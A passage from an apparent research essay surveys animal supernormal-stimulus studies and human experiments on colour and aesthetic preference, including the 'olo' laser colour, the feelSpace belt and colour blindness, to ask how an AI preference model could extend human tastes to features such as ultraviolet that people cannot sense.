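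Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, call a gradient open-ended if it does not decline within the range of stimuli considered. An open-ended gradient could still decline for stimuli stronger than those tested. They use the term "area shift" for curves that lean to one side without a new peak, which describes the bumblebees' behaviour in the first experiment fairly well.

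The physical quantity alone doesn't determine which kind of gradient an animal has. Male fritillaries preferred a faster flutter at every rate they could apparently see, but in a common green bottle fly, males' preference for flicker peaks at an intermediate rate. They prefer a light that pulses 178 times a second, which matches the wing flashes of young females, to lights that pulse at 110, 250 or 290. That rate indicates a suitable mate, while a faster one may indicate an old female or another male.

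Ultraviolet could be either kind of dimension, depending on how people came to sense it. If a wristband turned ultraviolet readings into vibrations, people would feel a stronger pattern as a more intense buzz. With a new kind of light receptor in the eye, a change in ultraviolet could instead alter a petal's hue, and liking usually peaks at a particular hue. An AI that worked out how human preferences extend along one of these dimensions would have little reason to apply the result to the other.

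Researchers can also mistake one kind of gradient for the other. In 1993 Enquist and Anthony Arak trained small neural networks to respond to a simple picture of a long-tailed bird and not to a second picture. The networks also responded to birds with even longer tails, which Enquist and Arak interpreted as peak shift. Freeman points out that the first picture had 6 active cells out of 36, and the second had 5. The four test pictures that drew a positive response had 7, 8, 8 and 9 active cells, and one of them looked nothing like the bird. The only published picture that drew a negative response had 4. The networks may just have learned to respond to pictures with more active cells, whether or not those cells formed a longer tail.

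### Ornaments a species never had

Other experiments add a feature the species lacks, rather than enlarging something familiar such as a tail or an egg. In 1998 Nancy Burley and Richard Symanski reported that female zebra finches and long-tailed finches preferred males wearing artificial white crests, although neither species has a crest. Crested males could not have shaped the females' preference, so it must have come from something else about how these birds see or choose.

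Freeman describes two similar cases. Alexandra Basolo found that female platyfish, whose males have plain tails, prefer males with a "sword", the long tail extension of the related swordtails. In the tropical túngara frog, males end their calls with a short "chuck" that stimulates a particular receptor in the female's inner ear. When Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand added the chuck to the call of a related species that never makes it, females of the related species found the call more attractive.

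Basolo's platyfish result is less clear evidence than it seems, because family trees of the group differ on whether the preference is older than the sword or the platyfish's ancestors had swords and lost them. If they lost them, the females' preference may be left over from a time when swords were common, and we could learn little from the result about how preferences extend to something truly new.

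### Accidents of perception or useful guides?

Biologists disagree about why such preferences exist. Some think they are by-products of how senses and brains work, which a new ornament happens to exploit. Others think they track something useful, such as food or a healthy mate, even if imperfectly. Lindsay and colleagues argue that a bias in the receiver is enough to start an ornament and drive its exaggeration, even if the preference does not evolve alongside it. They therefore suggest the by-product view as the null model of sexual selection, the explanation to assume until evidence supports a more elaborate one.

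Neural networks show how a preference for symmetry might arise as a by-product of learning to recognise patterns. Rufus Johnstone (1994) trained networks to recognise five patterns with the same number of active cells, one symmetrical and the others lopsided in different ways. The networks came to prefer the symmetrical pattern, even when he left it out of training, because the lopsided patterns deviated from symmetry in different directions and the symmetrical one was closest to their average. Freeman doubts that this establishes anything about real females, since nobody has shown that such networks work like an animal's recognition system.

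Freeman also criticises a pair of networks that Arak and Enquist trained to tell a profitable flower from an unprofitable one. The two flowers differed in only two cells, and each network came to rely on a different one. She blames the training, which stopped as soon as the networks did reasonably well, and argues that better training would have led both to use both cells. She may be right, but better training would still not determine how a network should respond to cells that had the same value in both flowers. The same applies to ultraviolet if it never varied in the garden photographs.

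The evidence on why gull chicks respond to the thin red rod is mixed. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the cause was the angle at which a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill. Ross-Smith tested this explanation and found little support for it. She found some evidence that chicks are born preferring certain kinds of food and are attracted to the rod because it resembles that food. The chicks chose food items that shared the rod's red colour, thinness and white stripes. But her experiments could not rule out the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's proposal that the response is a by-product of the chick's nervous system.

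A preference that tracks something useful in nature can also go wrong when someone manipulates the signal. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the red spot on one partner in pairs of yellow-legged gulls, and the other partner doubled its feeding effort. Extra effort may be a sensible response if a large spot normally indicates a bird in good condition, but here the researchers had changed the spot without changing the bird's condition.

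Researchers can also test whether a particular bias lies in the sense organ. Fritillaries favour rich orange in flowers as well as in mates, which might mean that their eyes are unusually sensitive to orange. Freeman measured the electrical output of the butterflies' retinas under light of different wavelengths and found no such bias. She could not rule out that males learn the preference from the orange females they usually meet.

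The debate matters for value extrapolation because the two views have different implications for how to extend a preference. If people like bold markings because such markings once led to ripe fruit, an AI might extend the preference to ultraviolet patterns that also indicate ripe fruit, and ignore those that don't. If the liking is a by-product of the visual system, it has no purpose that could guide an extension. It would still be a real preference, since people don't usually give up a taste when they learn it began as an accident.

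### How far the analogy holds

A supernormal stimulus exaggerates something the animal can sense. Even the crest, which was entirely new to the finches, had a colour and a shape they could see, and the frogs already had the receptor that the chuck stimulates. These signals are off-distribution but perceptible. By contrast, an ultraviolet pattern draws no response from someone viewing a photograph that does not reproduce it. The viewer has no response gradient that could peak or keep rising, and no unrewarded ultraviolet pattern from which a preference could shift away.

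Magnus's spinning models come closest to the problem, because the butterflies apparently cannot perceive the spin above a certain rate. Suppose someone had trained a preference model on the males' choices at rates up to 40 revolutions per second, where faster spin was always more attractive. If the preference model continued that trend, it would predict even stronger attraction at 60, but the males in fact lost interest at that rate. As with human visitors and ultraviolet petals, the correct prediction requires knowledge of the eye that cannot be learned from the choices alone.

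We also can't tell from the males' indifference above 50 revolutions what a fritillary with faster eyes would like. Its attraction might keep increasing, or peak at 70 and decline. The skippers that crashed into the apparatus show only that some butterflies are drawn to such rates, and skippers are a different kind of butterfly with different mates.

An animal's behaviour is also weak evidence of what is good for it. A songbird that keeps climbing back onto a giant plaster egg strongly prefers that egg by any behavioural measure, even though it leaves its own eggs to get cold.

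## Experiments on how human taste extends to unfamiliar stimuli

Unlike songbirds, which can only show which egg they prefer, people can rate how much they like something and describe what guided their choice. Psychologists have used both abilities to study taste, mostly with colours and pictures. The experiments below test competing explanations of where liking comes from, which have different implications for a colour nobody has ever seen. They all used features that people can sense, so they don't directly test preferences for ultraviolet.

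### Liking a colour for the things that have it

The psychologists Stephen Palmer and Karen Schloss proposed ecological valence theory in 2010. According to the theory, people like a colour as much as they like the things they associate with it. They like blue because of clear skies and clean water, and dislike dark yellow because of rotting food. Such preferences would steer people towards things that are good for them. They would also change with experience, for example when someone starts to support a football team that plays in red.

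Palmer and Schloss test the theory with a measure they call the weighted affective valence estimate, or WAVE. One group of people names objects that go with each colour. A second group rates how well each object matches the colour on the screen, and a third rates how much they like each object, going only by its name. The WAVE of a colour c is

W(c) = (1/n) Σ w(c, o) v(o)

Here n is the number of objects people associate with colour c, w(c, o) is how well object o matches the colour, from 0 to 1, and v(o) is how much people like the object. The researchers then compare the result with a fourth group's ratings of the colours themselves.

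In *A test of the ecological valence theory of color preference* (2022), Al-Rasheed, Franklin and Maule repeated the procedure with 409 students in Riyadh and 24 colours. For a saturated red, strawberries had a match of 0.75 and an average liking of 104, on a scale from −200 to 200. Blood had a match of 0.71 and an average liking of −68. If these were the only two objects, the red would have a WAVE of (0.75 × 104 − 0.71 × 68) / 2, or about 15.

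In the original American study, the WAVE accounted for 80% of the variation in how much people liked different colours, compared with 37% for a rival model based on signals from the eye's colour receptors. These figures are for group averages, and the theory is much worse at predicting what one person likes.

It also does worse outside the United States. Al-Rasheed and colleagues found that associated objects accounted for 50% of the variation in Saudi colour preferences. They cite over 60% for Britain, 37% for Japan and 23% for the Himba of northern Namibia. Among the Himba the relationship was reversed, and people preferred the colours they associated with things they disliked. Abstract associations such as love and peace accounted for only 29% of the Saudi variation on their own.

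The Saudi men and women had similar WAVEs for objects, with a correlation of 0.86, but their colour preferences had a correlation of only 0.38, which was not statistically significant. For example, women strongly liked a saturated purple that men disliked. Something besides the associated objects is therefore probably affecting which colours they like.

Associations do seem to have some effect, because people's liking for a colour changes when they think of objects that have that colour. Schloss and Heck (2017), in *Seasonal Changes in Color Preferences Are Linked to Variations in Environmental Colors*, asked 22 people in Providence, Rhode Island, to rate the same 37 colours nine times over 11 weeks of autumn. They also collected fallen leaves and identified which of the colours matched them. Liking for the leaf colours rose until a little before week 8, about when the trees were most colourful,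 and then fell. Liking for the other colours did not change significantly. Liking for the leaf colours rose most among people who liked autumn things such as hayrides and pumpkin spice lattes (a correlation of 0.49).

People also saw more of the leaf colours during those weeks, and mere exposure can increase liking. Schloss and Heck doubt that this explains the result, because participants disliked the leaf colours at first, and exposure can make people dislike such things more. But they didn't measure exposure, so they couldn't rule it out. A laboratory experiment they describe is better evidence that associations cause liking. People liked red more after looking at pictures of strawberries and roses, and slightly less after looking at pictures of blood and lesions. If a garden AI were trained on ratings collected in late October, those ratings might therefore partly reflect how the raters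 felt about Halloween.

### Learning what is rewarding

Other researchers explain taste as a by-product of learning to predict rewards. In the model that Aleem, Correa-Herran and Grzywacz (2020) present in *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values*, the aesthetic value of a thing is the reward a person expects from it:

v = m(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …)

The u's are the features that the person's brain registers, the w's are learned weights, and m is the person's motivation, from 0 to 1. The sum in brackets has the same form as the simple preference model for flower beds, but it describes the person instead of the AI. When the actual reward r arrives, each weight changes in proportion to the prediction error, r − v, multiplied by the amount of that feature.

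Suppose a hungry child (m = 1) whose weights are all 0 sees an apple with a redness of 0.8, and eating it brings a reward of 1. If the learning rate is 0.1, the weight on redness rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The expected reward of the next equally red apple is 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064. A painting of the apple shares some of its features, so the child will like the painting a little more too. A child with no appetite (m = 0) would not eat the apple and would learn nothing.

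Aleem and colleagues simulated viewers who learned about two features of pictures, visual balance and complexity. The simulated viewers gave the most typical pictures only moderate value, and gave higher value to pictures with more of both features than usual. This preference for exaggeration needs no special mechanism, because if a viewer learns positive weights from ordinary pictures, the weighted sum of the features keeps growing as the features grow.

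The simulated viewers could even overestimate how rewarding a picture would be. In the main simulation, the average reward from complexity peaks at about 0.75 when complexity is 0.75, then falls to about −0.2 at the maximum complexity of 1. A single positive weight cannot represent that fall, so the viewer expects the most complex pictures to be the most rewarding, much as the songbird prefers an egg too large to sit on.

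Aleem and colleagues also show mathematically that, under fairly general conditions, many models that don't use a simple weighted sum would favour exaggeration. Their evidence comes from simulations and proofs, not experiments on viewers. They say the model might explain exaggerated facial features in art, but painters' use of exaggeration doesn't show that people like a portrait more as its features become more extreme.

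The model also implies, awkwardly for value extrapolation, that a person's own taste can be as arbitrary as the garden AI's split between visible and ultraviolet markings that always matched. If two features always occur together in equal amounts, learning changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Two people with different starting weights could come to agree on the value of everything they had seen and still disagree about the first object that had one feature without the other.

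Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan (2022) model aesthetic value without food or any other outside reward. They propose that a thing has aesthetic value partly because it is easy to process now, and partly because experiencing it is expected to make future things easier to process. An unfamiliar tune is harder to process than a familiar one, but hearing it does more to make later music easier to process. Novelty can therefore raise or lower value, depending on how hard the new thing is to take in and how much the person expects to learn from it.

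### Following a rule or judging by resemblance

Aleem and colleagues' viewers extend a preference without thinking about it. People can also work out a rule, such as "the bluer one belongs on the left", and apply it to stimuli unlike any they have encountered. People trained to tell two similar stimuli apart therefore often show no peak shift. Their answers usually become more accurate towards the extremes, where the rule is easiest to apply.

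Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, tried to make people fall back on resemblance after they had learned a rule. University students learned to tell apart works by two imaginary artists. Each work consisted of nine coloured circles. One artist's circles might be slightly greener and smaller, and the other's slightly bluer and larger. The researchers told each student to pay attention to either colour or size. After 120 works with feedback, the students classified new works without feedback, including some with much more extreme colours or sizes.

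For one group, the property they had learned to use separated the artists on every test trial. For the other, it did so on only half the trials, and on the rest only the other property differed. Lee and Livesey compared the groups on trials where the learned property separated the artists. The first group's accuracy kept rising up to the most extreme works, while the second group's rose just beyond the training range and then fell slightly, as in peak shift.

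The drop in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance. It was clearer on trials that came straight after one where the rule had not helped. After a trial where the rule had worked, the same students' accuracy tended to keep rising. Lee and Livesey chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs repeating. Afterwards, 77 of the 89 students in the second group could identify the rule, so they had not simply forgotten it.

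A rising curve can also come from resemblance, if people treat a very wide range of stimuli as similar. To check this, Lee and Livesey asked participants how typical each work was of the artist. The first group rated the most extreme works as the least typical, even though they classified those works most accurately. They evidently knew that these works looked unlike the ones in training but still applied the rule to them.

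Which of the two patterns people show seems to depend on how easy the rule is to find and use. The studies that Lee and Livesey review found peak shift when the stimuli were complex, when people had to respond quickly, or when the feedback was unreliable. In an experiment by Livesey and McLaren with two shades of green, people who hadn't noticed the difference during training began the test with a peak-shifted curve. As the test went on, the curve changed to a steadily rising one, presumably because they worked out the rule.

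These experiments measured how people classify stimuli, not how much they like them. Someone who knows that Justin's circles are bluer has no reason to like the bluest ones most. People may also abandon a rule about taste once they see what it implies. For example, someone who believes that more salt improves soup may change their mind after tasting a very salty one.

Still, the distinction matters for features people cannot sense, because they can extend their preferences to such features by applying a rule but not by noticing a resemblance. The garden's owner could decide that bold markings are better and apply this rule to a chart of ultraviolet readings without ever seeing the pattern. It is less clear whether the owner would then have a preference about ultraviolet or only a consistent opinion about a chart.

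### Biases that appear in infancy

Some tastes may not depend on rules or rewards. Five-month-old babies have not yet formed associations with things like football teams or carved pumpkins, so if they respond to pictures in the same way as adults, the cause might be a bias in how the visual system works.

In *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences*, McAdams, Chambers and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of Van Gogh landscapes to 24 infants aged 18 to 40 weeks and timed how long they looked at each. Twenty adults saw similar pairs and tapped the painting they found more pleasant. Infants tended to look longer at the paintings adults preferred, but the correlation was only 0.35, so the two measures shared about 13% of their variation. Both groups favoured paintings with more variation in both brightness and saturation (the purity of a colour). Adults also preferred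 paintings with more green, but infants showed no such preference.

The link was much stronger for buildings. McAdams, Svobodova and colleagues (2025), in *The edge orientation entropy of natural scenes*, showed 26 infants pairs of black-and-white photographs of façades. How long the infants looked at a façade correlated at 0.78 with how pleasant adults in an earlier study had found it. Both groups favoured façades with edges running in many directions, such as ornate Renaissance fronts, over those with mostly horizontal and vertical lines, such as modern office blocks.

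The adults who rated the façades probably never thought about the distribution of edge directions, yet their ratings tracked it. Human judgments may therefore contain information about statistical structure that people couldn't describe. Developers might be able to use such judgments to learn how people respond to a pattern in ten thousand leaf angles, although a façade's ornament is far easier to see. The finding gives no reason to expect the same for ultraviolet light, because none reached the raters.

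Neither paper concludes that infants like what they look at. A baby may look longer at a picture because the picture stands out or is hard to take in. An early bias also need not be innate. By four months, infants have seen many faces, and the edges in faces also run in many directions. McAdams and colleagues suggest fitting infants with head-mounted cameras to find out how much their experience shapes these biases.

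The evidence for biases can be reconciled with the evidence for associations. The Van Gogh paper cites earlier work in which infants' looking times explained almost half the variation in adults' colour preferences. In Britain, associated objects explained over 60% of the variation. If both figures held for the same people and colours, they would add up to more than 100%, so the two explanations would have to overlap. For instance, people might like clear skies and ripe berries partly because they already like the colours, and the objects would then appear to cause that preference.

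Neither a fixed bias nor learned associations can explain these preferences alone. The liking rises and falls with the autumn leaves, which a fixed bias would not predict, and babies prefer to look at some things before they could have learned any associations with pumpkins.

### Tests of exaggeration in pictures

If people have a bias towards varied colours, they might prefer a painting with more colour contrast than the artist gave it. Laeng, Øvervoll and Ala-Pettersen (2025) tested this in *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions*. They stretched or compressed the range of saturation in 22 abstract paintings to raise or lower the colour contrast by 15%, 30% or 45%. People then saw each original beside an altered version and picked the one they liked better.

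People tended to pick whichever version had more contrast, and the tendency was stronger for larger changes. In a laboratory test, 30 students preferred the version with 15% more contrast to the original 64% of the time. They preferred the original to the version with 15% less contrast about as often. Nobody tested increases above 45%, and Laeng and colleagues suspect that the preference would reverse once the colours began to look unnatural.

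In a separate test, people noticed a 15% change only about a third of the time. Even so, the differences they noticed could explain their choices, without any effect from contrast changes they didn't notice. If people always picked the stronger version when they noticed a difference and guessed when they didn't, they would pick it about 66% of the time (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5), slightly more than they did.

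It is also uncertain whether people liked the stronger colours more. Earlier researchers had rotated all the hues in a painting, turning its reds to greens, for example, and found that people picked the original over the altered versions. Laeng and colleagues showed that this rotation tends to reduce colour contrast. They asked 31 students to rate originals and rotated versions one at a time, from 1 to 7. The originals averaged 4.42 and the three rotations averaged between 4.29 and 4.60, with no significant difference. Two months later, 20 of the same students saw all four versions side by side and picked the original nearly twice as often as any other.

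Eye tracking showed that when two versions appeared together, people looked more often and for longer at the one with more contrast, so they may have picked what caught their attention. Laeng and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the contrast-enhanced paintings one at a time, which would have been the most direct check of this explanation.

A preference model trained on these side-by-side choices would learn to score high-contrast paintings higher, even if viewers were indifferent to both versions. Xing raised a similar worry about uneven attention in an analysis of chatbot ratings, and in this experiment researchers recorded where people looked.

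Colour can also affect ratings of pictures shown one at a time. In *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2023) asked 33 people to rate 400 photographs in their original colours and with the saturation halved. Each person saw the two versions of a photograph about a day apart. On a scale from −100 to 100, pleasant photographs scored 30.8 with full saturation and 29.0 with half. The difference was small but statistically significant, and nobody reported noticing the change in saturation. Because the photographs were shown one at a time, the more colourful version could not have scored higher by drawing attention away from the other.

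Removing colour altogether made pleasant photographs less pleasant and unpleasant ones slightly less unpleasant, whereas halving the saturation made unpleasant photographs slightly more unpleasant. Lin and colleagues think that the presence of colour helps people understand a scene, which strengthens whatever feeling it provokes, while higher saturation is simply more pleasing as long as the picture looks natural.

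They never raised saturation above its original level, so their experiment didn't test exaggeration. The paintings went above the original level, but only by 45%. By contrast, the gulls' thin red rod and the butterflies' fastest spinning models were far outside anything the animals met in nature. Within the ranges tested, people's choices look like the start of a preference that keeps rising, but a curve that peaks at 60% and then drops would fit them equally well.

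### What the theories predict for a new colour

Ecological valence theory makes no prediction about how much someone would like a wholly new colour, shown as a plain patch on a screen, if they know of no object that has it. With no associated objects, n is 0 and the sum is empty, so the WAVE is 0 divided by 0. British and American participants tended to prefer colours with fewer associated objects, so they might also favour a colour with none. But Al-Rasheed and colleagues found no such pattern among Saudi students (the correlation was 0.04).

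In Aleem and colleagues' model, a feature that has never accompanied a reward can reasonably start with a weight of 0, so the new colour would add nothing to the value of the patch. The person might still like the patch for its brightness or its contrast with the background. But the researchers started their simulated viewers' weights at 0 for convenience, and they consider it an open question whether people are born without aesthetic preferences. If the new colour's weight started above or below 0, the person would like or dislike the colour from the outset, and past rewards could not explain why.

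In Brielmann and Dayan's model, the difficulty of processing the colour would lower its value, but the person might also have a lot to learn from it, which would raise its value. Someone who expected to see the colour every day would have more reason to welcome it than someone who expected never to see it again.

If the patch looked vivid, a built-in bias towards strong or varied colours would make the person like it immediately, and so would a rule that vivid colours are better. Someone who judged the patch by its resemblance to familiar colours would respond more weakly, because a truly new colour resembles them only slightly. But if it looked like a more extreme violet, people who like violet might like it even more than violet, as in peak shift.

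These differences would be hard to detect in a garden, because the owner would probably first see ultraviolet on flowers and all three accounts would predict that the owner would like it. Ecological valence theory would predict some liking from the start, because the colour would already be associated with pleasant objects. Aleem and colleagues' model would predict that liking grows as the flowers prove rewarding, and a bias towards vivid colours would predict liking at first sight. Their predictions would differ more clearly if the same colour later appeared on rotting fruit. The first two predict that the owner would then like the petals less, while a fixed bias predicts no change.

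## People who gain or lack a kind of perception

Researchers have shown people a colour outside the normal range and given others a signal for a direction they could not otherwise sense. They can also compare the preferences of people born without part of normal colour vision with everyone else's. Nobody can yet give the garden's owner ultraviolet vision and ask what the petals are like, so these cases are the closest we have to evidence of what people would like if they could sense more. Most of the studies, however, measured what people perceived or could do, not what they enjoyed.

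### A colour made with a laser

The human eye has three types of colour-sensing cell, called L, M and S cones because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Any ordinary light that excites M cones also excites at least one of the other types, so the brain normally never receives a signal from M cones alone.

*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle et al., 2025) describes a laser system called Oz that partly gets around this. The researchers mapped a patch of each participant's retina containing 1,000 to 2,000 cones and identified each cone's type. An almost invisible infrared beam then tracked the eye's constant small movements while a second laser fired about 100,000 tiny pulses of visible light a second, aimed only at the M cones. Participants saw a small coloured square slightly to one side of their gaze. The researchers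 called its colour "olo", after the coordinates 0, 1, 0 for the L, M and S cones.

The researchers estimated that only a third of the light absorbed by cones reached the intended cone, and the rest leaked into its neighbours. Participants therefore saw a weaker version of the colour that stimulating only M cones would produce.

The researchers measured olo by alternating it with an adjustable patch of light in the same place, while participants turned dials until the two matched. The most saturated teals in normal vision come from light of a single wavelength, in this case between 501 and 512 nm. Everyone who compared olo with these lights had to add white to olo to get a match. Adding white makes a colour paler, so undiluted olo must have been more saturated than any teal that ordinary light can produce. Participants rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the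 single-wavelength lights.

Only five people took part, three of whom co-wrote the paper and two of whom belonged to one of the laboratories involved. That would be a serious weakness if the evidence were only their descriptions, but the researchers mixed in trials where the pulses landed two cones away from their targets, and on those trials the square went back to the laser's ordinary colour. Participants could also tell which way a red line was tilted against an olo background, but could only guess when the pulses were off target.

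Experts disagree about whether olo is a new colour. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), the vision scientist John Mollon calls it "not a new hue" but an unusually saturated teal. He suspects people may have seen it before, because staring at the complementary colour and then looking at a blue-green light could have a similar effect. Whether that would match olo is still an open question. Khalil's *Scientists claim to have discovered 'new colour' no one has seen before* quotes another vision scientist, John Barbur, who considers the claim "open to argument". Ren Ng, who co-wrote the study and took part in it, compares seeing olo to seeing intense red for the first time after a lifetime of only pale pinks.

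Mollon and Ng agree that olo is a teal more saturated than those people normally see, so they disagree mainly about what counts as new. Whether olo counts as a new color makes some difference to how well an AI could predict people's liking for it. If olo is an extreme teal, the AI could at least start from how much people like ordinary teals. The experiments on paintings suggest that people might like the extra saturation, although their liking could fall at levels higher than those tested.

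Even the colour's appearance was hard to predict. Ng knew which cones the laser would target and guessed it would produce the "greenest green you never saw", according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists create a new color never before seen by human eyes*. The colour turned out to be blue-green. If an AI had accurately predicted how much Ng would like an intense green, its prediction would still have been about the wrong colour.

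In the tasks that Fong and colleagues describe, participants matched colours, named them and rated their saturation, but did not rate how much they liked them. The closest evidence of liking comes from Ng's comments to journalists. In Science Friday's *A Precisely Pointed Laser Allows People To See New Color 'Olo'* (2025), he calls seeing olo "a pleasure" and the colour "beautiful". He also says he was delighted that years of work were starting to pay off, and he told Dolan that the colour excited him because it was a sign of the laser's precision. An equally vivid orange might have pleased him just as much if it had been the sign of success.

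A better test could use the existing equipment and have people from outside the laboratory rate olo, the off-target version and the closest single-wavelength teal without knowing which was which. *Oz Vision* (Roorda, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oz has improved since the first experiment and that its display can now cover more than 5,000 cones. It describes two uses, producing colours outside the normal range and simulating the loss of cones in eye disease.

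Even a good rating of olo would only partly answer the question about ultraviolet, because olo is an unfamiliar color that carries no new information about petals or anything else in the world.

### A belt that points north

The feelSpace belt does the reverse, giving people new information through a familiar sensation. It has a compass and a ring of small motors around the waist, and the motor closest to north vibrates. As the wearer turns, the vibration moves around the body.

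In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks. Five others did the same amount of outdoor navigation training without a belt. Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space, and one said in the sixth week that space was "getting wider and deeper". The wearers did not report feeling the magnetic field itself.

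The wearers also filled in weekly questionnaires with a five-point scale. Their ratings rose by about 0.11 points a week for statements about how they perceived space and by about 0.13 for trust in their ability to navigate. Between the first week and the last, that came to roughly 0.7 and 0.8 points. Ratings for space perception showed no clear trend in the group without belts, but that group was so small that its results are also compatible with a rise of 0.14 points a week, slightly faster than the wearers' rise.

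Expectations could also explain some of the change, since the wearers knew what the belt was for and were told to pay attention to space. A useful comparison would be a belt that vibrated just as much but pointed in a direction unrelated to north.

In this study, König and colleagues led participants along winding paths and asked them to walk back to the start while remembering numbers. Neither the belt nor the training made a significant difference to their performance. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the paths, at about 20 metres, were short enough for people to manage with their sense of balance alone.

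They tried again with a much larger task. Twenty-seven people trained with the belt for six weeks and then explored a virtual town while wearing it. Another 26 explored the town without a belt or any training. When participants pointed towards buildings they could not see, the belt group's typical error was about 10 degrees smaller. The belt group also found their way to buildings about 44 seconds faster. Both effects were small by the usual statistical measure.

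With the belts switched off, the belt group's typical error in pointing north was 80 degrees smaller than the other group's. But the researchers had deliberately not told the other group where north was, so the difference is less impressive than it sounds. On the remaining tasks, practice might account for some of the belt group's improvement, because they had spent over two hours a day practising navigation during the six weeks.

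Blind people have more to gain from such a belt, since they cannot use landmarks to correct their course. Brandebusemeyer, Luther and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations*, gave eleven blind people a belt for seven weeks. After one week, the participants reported significantly less discomfort when crossing large junctions and open spaces, and by the end they also felt less discomfort on railway platforms. Ordinary roads had caused them little discomfort even before they had the belt. They felt more secure in unfamiliar places, and their confidence rose, although on platforms the increase was no longer significant after seven weeks.

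The study had no comparison group, and at least one author was affiliated with the company that sells the belt. The pandemic also limited the behavioural tests, and the reported results come from only four people. On the first day, they walked an average of 48 metres before straying too far from a straight line with the belt's north signal, and 38 metres without the belt. That difference was not statistically significant with so few people. The belt also didn't significantly improve their ability to turn through a given angle or point back to where they had started. People may have felt safer partly because they navigated better, but these tests are too small to establish that.

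### Liking the signal or liking what it does

The blind participants' comments suggest that they valued the belt for what it let them do. One learned a new route to work across a confusing junction, and said he tried it only because the belt made him feel safe. Another could use paths she had avoided because they lacked landmarks. None of the comments that Brandebusemeyer and colleagues quote praise the vibration itself.

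This makes north more like carbon monoxide in the glasshouse than like the markings on a petal. The blind participants wanted to cross roads safely before they put on the belt, so an AI could have predicted most of their reactions from their existing preferences, without knowing how north feels.

The sighted wearers are a less clear case, since they could enjoy a wider and deeper sense of space in its own right. König and colleagues gave them a questionnaire about the belt's appeal as a product and published those results separately. Schmidt and colleagues mention one finding from the earlier work, that people who trained more tended to view the belt more positively. Perhaps they came to like it as it became useful, but people who liked it from the start may also have trained more. Either way, we couldn't tell from this finding whether they liked the signal itself or liked knowing the way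 home.

It is also unclear how much of the signal the wearers still noticed and could therefore like. One of them reported using it "without being aware of it" by the sixth week, but in the questionnaires, the wearers' ratings of how consciously they noticed the belt rose over the seven weeks. It is also puzzling that wearers who agreed more strongly that they felt vibration tended to agree that they felt "something different".

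Other devices raise the same problem. Eagleman and Perrotta quote Roger Behm, a blind man who tried a device that turns a camera's picture into tingling on the tongue. He became "a little emotional" when he could reach out and pick up balls, 33 years after he had last seen anything. He was presumably moved by having something like sight again, not by the tingling. A deaf man who wore a vibrating wristband said after six months that he perceived sound "in my head". Eagleman and Perrotta, who are affiliated with the company that made the wristband, acknowledge that nobody can verify such a report. If it is accurate, a signal can stop feeling like the sense that carries it, and how much people like the original sensation may then not predict well how much they will like the new one.

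Infrared contact lenses send the new signal through the eye instead. In 2025 Yuqian Ma and colleagues described lenses containing particles that absorb near-infrared light and give off visible light. People wearing them could see flashing infrared signals. Mice wearing them chose a dark box over one lit with infrared, while mice without lenses showed no preference. The mice were indifferent to a feature until they could detect it, which is close to the pattern the garden AI would need to predict. But the lenses sent ordinary visible light to their retinas, and mice tend to avoid visible light anyway.

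The same issue would come up if people used such lenses to look at flowers. One version of the lenses shows different infrared wavelengths as different visible colours, and the designers choose which colour goes with which wavelength. Someone who liked an infrared pattern that appeared green might like it less if it appeared red. Researchers could test this by swapping the colours for the same people. If their preferences followed the visible colours and not the infrared wavelengths, they would have no preference about infrared as such.

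People who recover a missing sense gain the sense itself rather than a translation of it, but they may still dislike what they perceive, even if they wanted the sense. In 1963 Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace described a man, known as S.B., who had lost his sight as a baby and regained it in middle age after cornea transplants. He had wanted to see, and he enjoyed bright colours, but he found much of the world drab, disliked flaking paint and other blemishes, and became depressed. This is only one case, and his unhappiness may have had more to do with how his life changed than with how things looked.

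Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, have given researchers many more people to ask. The implants convey rhythm fairly well but pitch poorly. In surveys by Kate Gfeller and colleagues, many adults who had lost their hearing and later received an implant enjoyed music less than they used to. Children who were born deaf and got implants early often enjoy it, perhaps because they have no memory of how music sounded before. The children may be the better comparison for the garden's owner, who has no memory of ultraviolet petals either. But they grew up with the implant, whereas the owner would start with decades of experience of gardens without ultraviolet.

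### Colour-blind people's colour preferences

Red–green colour blindness allows a more direct test of how well preferences carry over to a richer kind of perception. People with the strongest form lack either L or M cones, so they cannot distinguish some colours that look very different to other people. If their preferences accurately predicted what people with all three cone types like, that would be some evidence that an AI could extend the preferences of people with three cone types to perception with a fourth.

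In 2015 Leticia Álvaro and colleagues asked people with and without this form of colour blindness to name colours and rate how much they liked them. People with full colour vision showed the usual pattern, liking blues most and yellowish greens least. The colour-blind participants had equally definite tastes, but they liked yellow most and liked blue much less than the others did.

A preference model trained on the colour-blind ratings would therefore have predicted everyone else's preferences poorly. It would have had trouble with reds and greens that its raters couldn't tell apart, and it would also have been wrong about yellow and blue, which both groups can easily distinguish. If the garden AI had learned from these raters, it might have planted yellow beds for visitors who would much rather have blue ones.

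A new kind of perception may change the preferences people already have, rather than only adding to them. Colour-blind people rank yellow and blue differently from people with full colour vision, which suggests that gaining the missing cones could change how someone ranks familiar colours. Karni and Vierø, by contrast, assume that a person's ranking of old outcomes stays the same when they become aware of new ones.

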